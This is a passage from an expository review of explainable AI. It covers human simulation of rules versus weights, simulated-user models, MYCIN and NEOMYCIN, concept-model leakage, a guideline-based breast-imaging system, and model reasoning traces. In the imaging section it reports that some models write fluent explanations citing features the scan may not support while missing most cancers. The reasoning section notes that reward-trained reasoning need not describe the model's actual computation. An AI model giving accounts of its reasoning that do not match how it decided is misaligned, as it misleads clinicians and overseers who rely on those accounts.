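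Each extra line in an explanation added three to four seconds to the time people took to answer correctly, and each newly defined concept added five to eight. Repeating a condition in another line added only about two. Some explanations defined a name for a combination of conditions, such as "windy" for "checking the news or coughing". People took 12 to 15 seconds longer with these than with explanations that spelled out the combination wherever it applied, although the researchers had expected the names to save time.

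Lage and colleagues extended the experiment a year later to 900 recruits, 367 of whom remained after screening, and added two tasks. They again found that new concepts slowed people most, by about six seconds each, compared with about one second for an extra line. People still took longer when a concept was named than when it was spelled out. They took 9 to 21 seconds longer to decide whether a change to the case would alter a recommendation's correctness than to predict a recommendation, and made more mistakes doing so.

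Within each task, the added complexity had little effect on accuracy, partly because the researchers told participants to put accuracy first and excluded those who did badly on practice questions. The results for named concepts may not hold for names that readers already know, since participants had only just learned the arbitrary meaning of "windy", and defining it added a line to read. The experiments also tested only one form of explanation, so they can't show whether rules are easier to follow than weights.

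### Rules against weights

Some studies comparing rules with weights found that rules helped people predict a model's answers, while the results of others favoured weights. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) suspected that the result depended on the data, the task and how readers used the explanation.

Participants did two tasks. In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's output for a case. In counterfactual simulation, a person changes the case so that the output changes, though here participants could change only one feature. The models were small neural networks that used six features to sort wines by quality and mushrooms by whether they were edible. Participants saw the outputs only as "Type 1" and "Type 2", so they couldn't rely on what they knew about wine or mushrooms.

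First, 24 students thought aloud while they used both kinds of explanation. The weights explanation was a table in which each feature's value was multiplied by a fixed number, and a positive total meant Type 2. The rules explanation was a tree. The researchers identified seven strategies:

| Task | Explanation | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Predict | Weights | Multiplied and added roughly, ignoring small contributions |
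| Predict | Weights | Skipped the arithmetic and judged by which features looked high and which way each one pushed |
| Predict | Rules | Followed the tree from the top |
| Change | Weights | Worked out how far the total was from zero and divided by one feature's weight |
| Change | Weights | Moved an influential feature until the change felt big enough |
| Change | Rules | Moved a feature past a threshold, usually at the top or bottom of the tree |
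| Change | Either | Repeated a change from an earlier case |

Readers who are given a weighted sum won't necessarily calculate it. One student needed to lower a mushroom's total by 290. Height had a weight of 90, so he divided 290 by 90 and got "3 point something". Others who saw the same kind of table never used the numbers.

The researchers recruited 340 participants online for the main experiment. Each saw rules, weights or a random mixture of the two. They made 40 predictions and then tried to change the model's output in 40 cases. They could see the explanation in half of the trials and had to rely on memory in the rest. The table shows the clearest differences between rules and weights.

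| Task | Data | Rules | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict with the explanation visible | Mushrooms | 78.7% | 65.6% |
| Predict from memory | Wine | 63.9% | 72.3% |
| Change the model's output | Wine | 26.8% | 43.6% |

People using a decision tree were much less accurate when they had to remember its rules. Once the tree was no longer shown, their accuracy fell from 78.7% to 63.9% on mushrooms and from 74.8% to 63.9% on wine. People who had learned weights did about as well without seeing them. One likely reason is that people can still use a rough impression such as "alcohol pushes towards Type 2" without the numbers, whereas forgetting a single threshold can send them down the wrong branch of a tree.

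The results also depended on the dataset. Rules may have done so well on the mushroom data because the features' effects were less linear, which suits a tree, or because the mushroom tree had two fewer leaves than the wine tree. When people tried to change the output on mushrooms, the two forms did not differ significantly.

The wine result for changing the output may partly reflect how faithfully each explanation matched the neural network. The trees and weights were approximations. The researchers chose cases so that the explanation agreed with the network 90% of the time, but this agreement wasn't guaranteed once a case was changed. They later simulated readers who moved a feature just past a threshold in the visible wine tree. This changed the tree's answer 61.3% of the time, but the network's answer only 33.2% of the time. When simulated readers used a rough impression of the weights,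 the answer from the weights changed 55.8% of the time and the network's answer 50.3%. People who saw rules may therefore have understood the tree well enough but failed because its thresholds were in the wrong places. A more faithful tree might remove much of the weights' advantage.

The sample was also selective, because another 300 people failed a comprehension screening and the results describe only 53% of those who tried. Ordinary readers would probably be less accurate with both forms. The experiment used only six features, so we can't tell from it how well people would read a table with 50 weights or a tree with hundreds of leaves.

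### A model of the reader

To explain these results, Bin Rawshan and colleagues built CoXAM, a computer model of a person using an explanation. It simulates a prediction in three stages.

**Memory.** CoXAM stores each weight as a separate item. A tree takes more items, because each question has a feature, a threshold and branches to remember. An item becomes easier to recall if the person has used it often and recently. Leaving out random noise and a penalty for a poor match, its strength is

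A = ln(t₁^−0.5 + t₂^−0.5 + …)

where each t is the time since one use of the item. Suppose someone saw a weight 25 and 100 seconds ago. Its strength is ln(0.2 + 0.1), or about −1.2. A threshold that she saw only once, 100 seconds ago, has a strength of ln(0.1), or about −2.3. If she can recall only items stronger than −2, she remembers the weight and forgets the threshold.

**Noisy evidence.** CoXAM then calculates how clearly the recalled information favours one answer. For weights, the evidence E is the size of the total divided by the sum of the sizes of the contributions. Contributions of +5, +3 and −2 give 6/10, or 0.6, while +5 and −4 give 1/9, or about 0.11. For a tree, the evidence is stronger when the values on the path are far from the thresholds.

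The person considers this evidence until she is sure enough to answer. The chance that she chooses the side it favours is about

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−2aE/n²))

where a is how much effort she makes and n is how noisy her thinking is. With a = 3 and n = 1, the clear case gives a 97% chance and the close one 66%. By a companion formula, the close case also takes nearly twice as long. CoXAM makes a random choice in 5% of trials to allow for slips.

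**Choice of strategy.** CoXAM scores each strategy by its chance of giving the right answer minus a penalty for time:

value = accuracy − γ × seconds

In the simulations with the wine explanation visible, following the tree was 72.1% accurate and took 8.7 seconds, while judging by a rough impression of the weights was 75.5% accurate and took 11.2 seconds. Each strategy's value is its accuracy minus a penalty, γ, for every second it takes. The rough impression has the higher value when γ is 0.01 (0.643 against 0.634), but the tree does when γ is 0.02 (0.547 against 0.531). A patient reader can therefore do better with weights and a hurried one with a tree. CoXAM doesn't have these figures in advance, so it learns by trial and error on other datasets which strategies tend to have the highest value.

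When the task is to change the output, CoXAM's second stage instead uses one of the four strategies to pick a feature and how much to change it. A separate setting controls how far past the apparent boundary the person goes.

The researchers adjusted three settings to fit each participant, then compared simulated with human accuracy across 12 combinations of data, explanation and visibility. The correlation was 0.91 for predictions, with a typical error of 1.8 percentage points, and 0.72 for changing the output, with a typical error of 5.5 points. CoXAM also matched individual predictions better than simpler models did, such as one that follows the tree with occasional random errors. The exception was the mushroom data, where that model scored slightly better after a penalty for CoXAM's extra settings.

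These are good fits, but CoXAM was fitted to the same responses that it reproduced. A stricter test would be to predict the results for a new dataset or explanation before running the experiment. The fit is also only indirect evidence of participants' strategies. For instance, CoXAM's estimate is that participants used the strategy of repeating an earlier change in about 43% of their attempts to change the output with rules. Nobody observed them doing this in the main experiment, and other strategies might lead to similar choices.

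### Readers who compare cases

CoXAM covers rules and weights but not examples. The same team's related model, CoAX, includes memory of past cases because many people used weights by recalling such cases. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) compared attribution scores with importance scores. Attribution scores show how strongly each feature pushed the AI's answer and in which direction. Importance scores show how strongly features supported the answer, but they don't show which answer that was, and they leave out features that counted against it.

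When 20 students thought aloud, everyone who saw attribution scores roughly added them up. Students who saw importance scores used three strategies. Some guessed the direction of each feature's effect, which the scores didn't show, and then added. Others looked for earlier cases that were similar on the most important features. A few looked for patterns in the scores and ignored the features' actual values. For example, they expected a wine to be Type 1 whenever its vinegar taint had a higher importance score than its alcohol. This strategy is unreliable because features with very different values can have the same importance score.

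To simulate comparison with past cases, CoAX uses a psychological theory called the Generalized Context Model. A remembered case counts for more if it is similar and recent:

S = exp(−αd) / √t

Here d is the distance between the cases, t is the time since the person saw the remembered case, and α is how sharply she discriminates. Suppose she remembers a Type 1 wine at distance 1 and a Type 2 wine at distance 2, and α is 1. If both memories are equally old, the Type 1 wine has 73% of the total similarity, so she answers Type 1 with 73% probability. If she saw the Type 1 wine 100 seconds ago and the Type 2 wine 25 seconds ago, the probability falls to 58%. A format that gives the answer of the nearest case would give Type 1 both times.

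The main study had 335 participants, after screening excluded 165 others, and used five features from data on wine, incomes or forests. CoAX inferred that people ignored the importance scores in 22–35% of the sessions that showed them. When attribution scores were visible, it inferred that everyone added the scores, except people whose answers were best described as random. Showing the direction of each score, a small change in format, thus seems to have made people reason much more alike.

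Another reason attribution scores make prediction easy is that their total indicates the model's answer, so someone can predict that answer without learning anything about wine or the model. The trials without explanations are a better test of learning. In those trials, people who had trained with either kind of score generally did better than people who had never seen an explanation, although the differences varied between datasets.

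Bin Rawshan and colleagues then ran experiments using only simulated people. As the number of features rose from one to nine, accuracy fell for simulated people without explanations and rose for those given attribution scores. The researchers present this as a hypothesis for future studies to test on real people.

### Choosing a format with simulated users

The wine and mushroom results show why simulation is attractive. If the better format depends on the data, the task and whether readers have the explanation in front of them, a general ranking is of little use, and testing every combination on people would be expensive. Designers can use a simulated reader to try many formats on their own data before testing any on people.

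CoXAM and CoAX are useful for this because they can reproduce human errors, such as forgetting a threshold or giving up on arithmetic. But they include only the strategies programmed into them. The students who supplied those strategies may not reason like doctors or loan applicants, so a new group of readers requires another think-aloud study, as does a new format. For example, CoXAM could convert an ordered rule list into an "or of ands" formula, but that would not capture whatever makes the list easier or harder to read.

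Using language models avoids that work, since they can read an explanation in almost any format. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, used 14 language models in place of the participants in adapted versions of five earlier studies. They aimed to reproduce the explanations' original ranking, even if the scores differed. The average rank correlation was 0.65, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

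That average is less impressive than it sounds because three of the five studies ranked only three conditions each, and half of the six possible orders of three items have a correlation of at least 0.5 with the correct one. The language models did worst at ranking ways for a refused loan applicant to change the outcome (0.51) and explanations for people trying to improve a model (0.57). In the second case, people's results differed little between the explanations, which also overlapped. Kenny and colleagues conclude that such rankings are most reliable for clearly different kinds of explanation with large effects, and recommend using them alongside tests on people.

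A language model may also predict another model's answers correctly without using the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked four language models, called simulators, to predict how another model would classify texts, for example when sorting short biographies by profession. They balanced the cases so that the other model was wrong in half of them. On several datasets, the simulators predicted more than 70% of the other model's answers from the task description, without any explanation or example of its behaviour. They apparently solved the task themselves and made some of the same mistakes. Explanations added little for three of the simulators, and the fourth showed a different pattern.

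Hiding the class names, so that "surgeon" becomes "Class 0", prevents this shortcut but creates another. Poché and colleagues added a fake explanation that only revealed which name belonged to which class. It scored higher than every real concept-based explanation they tested, although it contained no information about how the model decided. They recommend including such a fake as a baseline, using several simulators and choosing more cases where the model is wrong.

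Language models are probably also poor at detecting when people would struggle to remember an explanation. Unless the designer removes the explanation, a simulator can reread every threshold, so it would probably miss the drop in accuracy that people showed when the tree disappeared. The title of *Lost in Simulation* (2026), a paper from outside explanation research, similarly calls simulated users "unreliable proxies" for people in tests of AI agents.

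Researchers can reasonably use simulation to discard formats that do badly with several different simulators, and to find cases where the remaining formats should give different results. Tests on people can then concentrate on those cases. Formats with similar simulated scores should all be kept, since simulators are least reliable on small differences.

Designers should also keep any format that matches how the intended readers make the decision themselves. These simulations measure how well someone can predict or change a model's output, and a format can do well on that even if it is nothing like how readers would reason unaided. For example, if simulated readers predict a loan model slightly better from weights, that is a weak reason to give weights to a loan officer who reasons with two rules and wants to check the model against them.

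## Making intermediate decision steps explicit

Rules, weights and examples can lead straight from features to a decision, but people often draw intermediate conclusions. A doctor treating an infection might ask whether the patient is a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences. Suppose steroid treatment, leukaemia, alcoholism and sickle-cell disease each make three unusual bacteria more likely. Linking each risk factor directly to each bacterium takes 12 rules. With "compromised host" as an intermediate step, seven are enough, because four rules lead to it and three lead from it. A fifth risk factor would add three rules without the intermediate step, but only one with it.

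The step also lets a doctor who doubts the conclusion check whether the mistake lies in calling the patient a compromised host or in the inferences drawn from that. Newly defined concepts slowed participants in Lage and colleagues' experiments, but this term should not slow doctors, because they already know it.

The seven rules can replace the 12 only if every risk factor supports the three bacteria in the same proportions, which may not be true of real rules. Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, gives examples from MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s. On a scale where 1 means certain, steroids supported E. coli with a strength of 0.4 and Klebsiella, another bacterium, with 0.2, while a low white-cell count supported them with 0.75 and 0.5. If strengths multiply along a chain, every risk factor linked through "compromised host" must support E. coli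 and Klebsiella in the same ratio. The ratio is 2 for steroids and 1.5 for the low cell count, so a single shared step cannot reproduce both rules exactly. The designer has to give up some detail or keep some direct links between risk factors and bacteria.

### MYCIN's chain of rules

Researchers at Stanford built MYCIN to recommend treatments for certain infections. They wrote experts' knowledge as if-then rules, and the program worked backward from their conclusions to their conditions. To identify the organism causing an infection, it found the rules with conclusions about organisms and treated their conditions as new questions. It answered those questions using other rules or, when necessary, input from the user.

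Under the steroids rule, there is evidence for E. coli, Klebsiella or Pseudomonas if four conditions hold: the infection is meningitis, the evidence about the organism is only circumstantial, the meningitis is bacterial, and the patient is receiving corticosteroids.

In one consultation, MYCIN asked whether a patient called J. Smith was a compromised host. Instead of answering, the user typed WHY three times, and each time the program printed the next rule in the chain:

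1. If he is not a compromised host, he is not immunosuppressed.
2. If he is not immunosuppressed, he has not received corticosteroids.
3. If he is receiving corticosteroids, the organism may be E. coli, Klebsiella or Pseudomonas.

With the third rule, MYCIN also listed the conditions it had already established, including that the meningitis was bacterial. When the user answered no, MYCIN concluded that J. Smith had received no steroids. It therefore did not need to ask about them, and the steroids rule did not apply.

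A displayed step affects the answer if changing the step can change what follows. MYCIN's steps meet this condition. If the user had answered yes, the first two rules would not have applied and the question about steroids would have remained unresolved. MYCIN printed the rules it ran, so the explanation was faithful.

### What the rules left out

Clancey wanted to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students and found that even a faithful chain of rules explained much less than a student needed. It could not show why MYCIN considered one hypothesis before another. MYCIN tried the rules for each goal in numerical order, and the rules were numbered in the order they had been entered. It considered alcoholism before steroids only because the alcoholism rule was number 535 and the steroids rule was number 543.

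The conditions in a MYCIN rule were in a deliberate order, but the rule didn't record the reason for it. Hasling, Clancey and Rennels (1983), in *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System*, point out that MYCIN established meningitis before asking whether it was bacterial because the people who wrote the rules were working from general diseases to specific ones. MYCIN could print both conditions but not that plan. In a rule about alcoholism, a condition that the patient was at least 17 came before the one about drinking, which stopped the program from asking whether a child was an alcoholic. The rule didn't mark the age condition as a safeguard rather than medical evidence.

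The chain also could not show why a rule was true. One rule said not to prescribe tetracycline, an antibiotic, to children under eight. The drug binds to growing bone and permanently discolours the teeth, but MYCIN did not contain this reason. A doctor who knows it can tell when to break the rule, for example when the infection might kill the child and stained teeth are the lesser harm.

Clancey sorted the missing knowledge into three kinds:

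| Kind | What it covers | Example for the steroids rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | The plan for what to consider and when | Early on, ask about anything that would widen the range of possible causes |
| Structure | The categories that connect the plan to medical facts | Steroids can make someone a compromised host, and compromised hosts get unusual infections |
| Support | Why the rule is true | Steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause disease |

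Many useful intermediate steps come from structure. MYCIN's rule about white cells went directly from a count below 2.5 to three bacteria. Clancey filled in the steps between them. The low count is a form of immunosuppression, which makes the patient a compromised host, vulnerable to bacteria already in the body, including the three in the rule. The added concepts are more general than the original ones and connect an unfamiliar rule to a pattern that students have met before.

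Support is different, because experts may not use it when they decide. When the researchers asked doctors to justify rules they followed, the doctors often couldn't, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they had taken. Adding the chemistry of tetracycline to an explanation may help a student remember the rule, but it doesn't bring the explanation closer to the doctor's reasoning. Such additions also have no natural stopping point, since each cause has its own causes.

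A causal story can reverse the order of the doctor's reasoning. Clancey found that doctors very often used the diagnosis to work out where bacteria had entered the body, then used the causal story to check that everything fitted. A causal explanation might instead begin with the point of entry, because bacteria have to enter the body before they can reach the brain.

### A physician's strategy as tasks and metarules

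In *NEOMYCIN*, Clancey and Letsinger described a new version of MYCIN that stored its diagnostic strategy separately from the medical facts. The strategy consists of tasks that a doctor tries to do, such as testing a hypothesis or narrowing down the possible diagnoses. Metarules carry out these tasks. They are if-then rules about how to proceed that don't mention any particular disease.

For example, under one metarule, the program pursues any unusual causes of a disease. When the current hypothesis is bacterial meningitis, it looks up the causes that its disease hierarchy labels as unusual, finds groups of bacteria such as Listeria, and considers each in turn. Under another metarule, when two possible diagnoses differ in some feature of the disease process, such as its location, the program asks a question that would distinguish them.

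NEOMYCIN's overall plan also differs from MYCIN's. A stiff neck and a headache suggest meningitis, so a doctor often starts in the middle of the hierarchy. NEOMYCIN then moves up the hierarchy to check that the illness is an infection rather than something such as an injury or a tumour, before moving down to find the type of meningitis and the organism. MYCIN didn't need to consider tumours, because its users had already decided that the patient probably had an infection.

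Storing the strategy in this form let the program include it in explanations. Hasling and colleagues give an example in which NEOMYCIN asks whether a patient has been in hospital recently. When the user types WHY, it replies that it is rounding out the diagnostic information by looking generally into her medical history, and that some useful general questions remain. MYCIN would have printed a rule about a particular organism. NEOMYCIN's explanation is also faithful, because it is generated from the metarules that chose the question.

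It is less certain how faithfully the model reflects the physician's reasoning. *Acquiring, Representing, and Evaluating a Competence Model of Diagnostic Strategy* (Clancey, 1985) describes how Clancey built the model from one physician, an unusually good teacher, who worked through cases and requested information in any order he liked. Unlike most researchers who use think-aloud studies, Clancey often interrupted to ask why the physician had thought of a question. He did this before giving the answer, so that the new information could not suggest a reason in hindsight. But as Ericsson and Simon warned, having to explain one's thinking can change it.

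Clancey also supplied part of the program's strategy himself. The physician's remarks to students confirmed that the search should look up and then down the hierarchy, but Clancey's confidence that the search was complete came mostly from mathematical reasoning about sets, which the physician had never mentioned.

### How Clancey evaluated NEOMYCIN

Clancey evaluated the program under four heads:

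| Head | Question | Evidence by 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Does it work, and do its questions and diagnoses match the expert's? | Conclusions reasonably close to MYCIN's on ten cases from an earlier double-blind evaluation of MYCIN |
| Articulation | Do its explanations match what an expert teacher tells students? | A prototype whose wording seemed close to the expert's |
| Accuracy | Does it model human reasoning? | Arguments for one design over another |
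| Completeness | Does it cover all of diagnosis? | A list of omissions, such as how a disease develops over time |

He acknowledged that he could only set out the issues and had no completed formal experiments to report.

The ten cases are weak evidence that NEOMYCIN reasoned like a doctor, because MYCIN, which clearly did not, reached similar conclusions on the same cases. They suggest that adopting a more human strategy didn't ruin the program's diagnoses, even though its task was harder. MYCIN's users told it at the start that the patient had meningitis, while NEOMYCIN had to infer this from complaints such as a headache.

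A more informative test would compare individual steps. In one case, the physician heard that the patient had double vision, inferred raised pressure in the skull and used that conclusion immediately. NEOMYCIN gathered more evidence first, because its rule made the conclusion likely but not certain. Clancey considered three explanations for the difference. The rule might be too weak, the physician might not have known of anything that could overturn the conclusion, or he might have accepted it provisionally. Clancey built the second explanation into the program, although he expected most researchers to prefer the third. He proposed constructing cases in which the second explanation would make the program behave differently from a person.

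He also had a promising idea for testing articulation, using transcripts of six classroom sessions. In these sessions, one student questioned another who was pretending to be ill, and the teacher interrupted when the questioning went wrong. A good model of the teacher's strategy should predict when he would interrupt and what he would say. The test would have compared the displayed steps with a person's own words, but the program's medical knowledge did not yet cover enough of the cases.

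### Steps that experts skip

Clancey's hardest problem was that experts leave out steps. With practice, a chain of small inferences becomes a single association, and doctors start asking every patient a question they once used to test a particular hypothesis. An observer can't tell whether the doctor is testing that hypothesis or asking the question out of routine.

Clancey therefore described NEOMYCIN as a model of competence. It represents steps that experts could spell out when reasoning carefully, but not necessarily the ones they take in routine cases. According to Clancey, only a beginner who knew the right procedure, or an expert with a difficult case, would consciously follow many of these steps. He suggested giving experts difficult problems to reveal them.

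This makes it harder to judge how faithfully an explanation reflects human reasoning. An explanation that goes from a low white-cell count through "immunosuppressed" and "compromised host" to E. coli may match a doctor's reasoning well when the doctor is being careful and badly when the doctor is in a hurry. A specialist checking a routine decision may want only the first and last steps, with the others available on request, while a trainee needs all of them.

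Spelling out the steps also helps a teacher find out where a student went wrong. In one of the classroom sessions, students asked a classmate who was pretending to have a sore throat whether gargling helped and whether it was worse at certain times of day. The teacher interrupted to ask whether the answers would help them choose between diagnoses. Clancey offered two interpretations. The students might have had the right strategy, following up a symptom, but not known which questions were useful. Or they might have had no idea what causes sore throats and been collecting details in the hope that one would suggest something. They would need different help in each case.

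In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) concluded that the division into strategy, structure and support held up. He regretted calling the strategy "domain-independent" and preferred "domain-general". He thought the original term had led some people to dismiss the idea of storing medical facts separately from the procedure that used them.

His view of support changed more. He had treated a rule's justification as an objective record of why the rule was correct. By 1993 he thought it should record what had been wrong with the previous version in use, because people can give many justifications for or against a rule as circumstances change. He also stopped equating a list of rules with knowledge. He had once labelled a printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", but now thought "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know" would have been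 a better label.

Clancey also identified a drawback of making steps explicit. NEOMYCIN had a metarule to ask general questions before specific ones. A designer could replace it with the conditions that make asking general questions first worthwhile, such as being in a hurry and looking for a rare finding. The program would need information about how rare each finding is and whether the doctor is in a hurry. It might also skip general questions that would have helped in situations the designer hadn't foreseen.

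### Concept models with links between concepts

MYCIN's users typed in the facts, but many current systems have to recognise them in images. An ordinary concept bottleneck model feeds all its concepts directly into the answer, so it has only one layer of steps. CREAM, built by Kalampalikis and colleagues, lets the designer specify in a diagram which concepts depend on one another and which affect each answer. In their clothing example, "clothes" leads to "tops", and "tops" leads to "T-shirt", "pullover" and "shirt". The model leaves out any connection that the diagram rules out.

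The researchers tested whether this prevents leakage. Their dataset has ten types of item and eight concepts. T-shirts, pullovers and shirts all have the same two concepts, "clothes" and "tops", and three types of footwear also have the same concepts as each other. Someone who knew only the true concepts could identify the other four types but would have to guess within each group of three. If all ten types are equally common, the best possible accuracy from the concepts alone is (4 + 1 + 1)/10, or 60%.

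| Connections the designer restricted | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary concept bottleneck model) | 91.2% |
| Between concepts only | 67.6% |
| From concepts to answers only | 57.3% |
| Both | 57.1% |

The ordinary model's accuracy was 31 points higher than its concepts could support. Restricting which concepts could affect each answer removed the measurable leakage, but restricting only the links between concepts left some. A plausible diagram of how concepts relate is therefore not enough to show that the answer depends on them in the intended way.

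The links between concepts also work differently from how the diagram suggests. CREAM keeps hidden numbers for each concept and calculates the score for "tops" from the numbers behind both "tops" and "clothes". It never uses the "clothes" score itself, although a reader would assume that the model first decides the item is clothing and then uses that conclusion to decide that it is a top. If a user corrects the "clothes" score in the usual way, neither the "tops" score nor the answer changes. To pass the correction on, the model has to calculate which hidden number would have produced the corrected score and then recalculate everything after it. This requires limiting each concept to one hidden number, which slightly reduces accuracy. The answer "T-shirt" does depend on the "tops" score, even without this procedure.

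The full version of CREAM adds a side channel of unnamed information, which raises accuracy on the same items to 92.4%. Kalampalikis and colleagues estimate that 80% of this model's predictive power comes from the concepts, well above the 50% they recommend as a minimum. But the 80% is an average. The concepts are enough to identify trousers, and the side channel's signal for trousers hardly varied from image to image. For a T-shirt, the concepts only narrow the answer to three types, and the side channel determines which one the model picks. An explanation that read "clothes, tops, T-shirt" would omit the side channel's role in that last step.

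### A breast-imaging system built on a guideline

Some newer systems take their steps from a professional guideline. *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning* (Harmanani, Long and colleagues, 2026) presents MedCBR, which uses the standard radiologists follow to describe breast scans and grade how suspicious they are. For each scan, the system predicts whether the lesion is malignant and which of the guideline's features, such as a spiky margin, are present. A language model then writes an explanation that interprets each feature, weighs the features together, assigns a grade and recommends a follow-up.

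The explanation reads as if the features led to the diagnosis, but the system computes them separately. If h is the list of numbers that it extracts from the image, then

diagnosis = q(h), features = g(h), explanation = R(diagnosis, features, guideline)

The diagnosis does not depend on the features or the explanation. If a radiologist corrected the margin from spiky to smooth, the explanation might change, but the predicted diagnosis would not. The language model's instructions begin "Assuming the diagnosis is correct". In one mammogram, the system found several suspicious features but correctly predicted a benign lesion, and the language model explained how such features could be compatible with low risk. This explanation may justify the diagnosis well, but it does not describe how the system reached it. The features can affect the grade and the recommended follow-up, because the language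 model produces those.

To assess the explanations, a radiologist scored 20 randomly chosen cases without knowing the true diagnoses. The rubric had three parts: whether the explanation interpreted each feature correctly, combined the features as the guideline requires, and assigned the right grade given those features. A wrong grade earned 0.8 of a point if it still correctly implied benign or malignant. The table compares MedCBR on ultrasound scans with MedGemma, a medical model, and Qwen2.5-VL, a general-purpose one, both of which received the image and the guideline. The last column is based on 379 cases.

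| System | Interpreting features | Combining features | Assigning the grade | Cancers detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCBR | 95.4% | 98.3% | 86.0% | 82.5% |
| MedGemma | 100% | 100% | 99.0% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 100% | 100% | 98.0% | 30.0% |

The two systems with nearly perfect explanations missed about two-thirds of the cancers. Harmanani and colleagues suspect that these systems mention whichever features make the simplest story, even if the image doesn't support them. The rubric can't detect this, because it checks whether the reasoning follows from the stated features and not whether those features are in the scan. It therefore measures how closely an explanation follows the guideline, which is useful but isn't evidence of faithfulness. The scores also come from a single radiologist, so we can't tell whether another would have agreed.

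The researchers did test a version in which the diagnosis has to pass through the features. They measured accuracy on the scans by how often a model ranks a random malignant case above a random benign one. This version scored 92.0% on ultrasound, against 94.2% for MedCBR, and 83.1% on mammograms, against 84.0%. The same change reduced accuracy much more when the task was to name bird species, from 86.1% to 72.9%. For breast scans, then, a hospital could make the diagnosis depend on the features and lose about one or two points of accuracy. Leakage would still be possible, but a radiologist who corrected a misread margin could see whether the diagnosis changed.

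## Written reasoning by language models compared with human reasoning

MedCBR's explanations come after the diagnosis, but many language models now write out reasoning before they answer. This text can affect the answer because the model takes it as input.

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. *State over Tokens* writes the process as

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

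S₀ is the user's question, M is the model, and ⊕ means adding a new token to the end. The model writes its reasoning and then its answer one token at a time, processing the question and everything it has written so far to produce each token.

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes how written reasoning became standard for language models. Researchers first found that models solved more problems when prompted to think step by step. They then trained models on reasoning that had led to correct answers, and now they train models by rewarding reasoning that ends in success. A model can earn that reward without reasoning as a person would or accurately describing its own computation.

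Written reasoning can express almost any procedure that people can put into words, including the loan officer's two tests, a sum of points or a comparison with past cases, but the text can be very long. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on computer chips, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash writes 4,600 tokens per answer on a 2026 mathematics competition at a low effort setting and 11,400 at a high one. The open questions are whether the written steps resemble people's and whether the model actually follows them to reach its answer.

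### Kinds of thinking in human and model transcripts

Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, compared people and models on the same 30 problems, none of which required expertise. Ten were mathematical or scientific story problems, ten asked for a diagnosis and a remedy, and ten were open-ended case analyses. The researchers collected 1,346 think-aloud transcripts from 236 people and one reasoning text per problem from each of 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download.

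Their coding scheme has 28 elements of reasoning in four groups:

| Group | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Invariants | Properties that valid reasoning keeps throughout | Logical coherence |
| Meta-cognitive controls | Monitoring and directing one's own thinking | Self-awareness, goal management |
| Representations | Ways of organising information | Sequential, causal or spatial organisation |
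| Operations | Actions that build or change a line of thought | Verification, backtracking |

GPT-4.1, a language model from 2025, marked where each element appeared and scored it 0 if absent, 1 if partly present and 2 if present. Longer texts contain more elements, so the researchers adjusted each score s for the number of words w:

s′ = s × ln 368 / ln w

The median text had 368 words. A score of 2 in a text of 1,000 words becomes about 1.7.

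Every element that people used also appeared in the models' texts, and 25 of the 28 scored higher there than in people's texts. The table shows some of the average scores.

| Element | People, all answers | Models, all answers | People, correct answers | Models, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical coherence | 1.32 | 1.90 | 1.81 | 1.94 |
| Sequential organisation | 1.09 | 1.82 | 1.50 | 1.89 |
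| Verification | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Self-awareness | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Context awareness | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.49 |

Li and colleagues emphasise that people scored higher than language models on self-awareness and context awareness. In one problem, a close friend takes a day or two to answer texts. One participant said this hurt because timely texting was how they stayed connected. The model Olmo-3-7B instead began by breaking down "the situation the user described".

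Some of the differences probably arise because the models answered correctly more often. About 80% of their answers were judged correct, compared with 38% of the human answers. Among correct answers, the models scored slightly higher on self-awareness, and the gap in sequential organisation shrank from 0.73 to 0.39. The standard of correctness may also favour models, because GPT-4.1 judged each answer against a reference, and for problems without a checkable solution the reference came from another language model.

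The contrast is clearer in incorrect transcripts, where people's average score for logical coherence was 1.02, compared with 1.81 in correct ones. The models' score fell by less than 0.2. A reader who expects faulty reasoning to sound muddled will therefore miss many of a model's mistakes.

People and models also responded differently to open-ended problems. People's scores for goal management and self-awareness were about 0.1 higher on the case analyses than on the story problems, while the models' scores were 0.39 and 0.16 lower. The models checked their work much less on the case analyses, while people checked theirs about as often on both. Li and colleagues think models check mainly where they can recompute an answer, which would fit the models' training on problems with verifiable answers.

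The order of thinking also differed. In a larger collection of model texts, models most often started building a solution immediately, but successful texts tended to identify the relevant features first. The researchers wrote instructions based on the successful order. These instructions raised the accuracy of the five strongest models by 9.7 percentage points on open-ended problems but made the five weakest less accurate overall. The stronger models could evidently follow a better order that they did not use by default.

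The scheme counts kinds of thinking regardless of content. Checking an applicant's debt share and checking the age of her car would both count as verification, so two texts could have identical scores without sharing any features or decision steps. When people think aloud, they also leave out steps they have practised, which may explain some of their lower scores.

Which part of a model's output researchers compare with human speech also matters. The reasoning is closer to thinking aloud than the solution that follows, which is a tidied version. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) found that evaluation made up 18.8% of the steps in models' reasoning but only 5.4% in their solutions.

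### Models imitating students

A designer without transcripts might ask a language model to think aloud as the intended reader would. Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026), in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, tested this with 630 remarks that ten students made while solving chemistry problems in a tutoring program. They told GPT-4.1 to act as a novice and produce the student's next remark, giving it either the previous remark alone or that remark plus the problem, the student's earlier inputs and the tutor's feedback.

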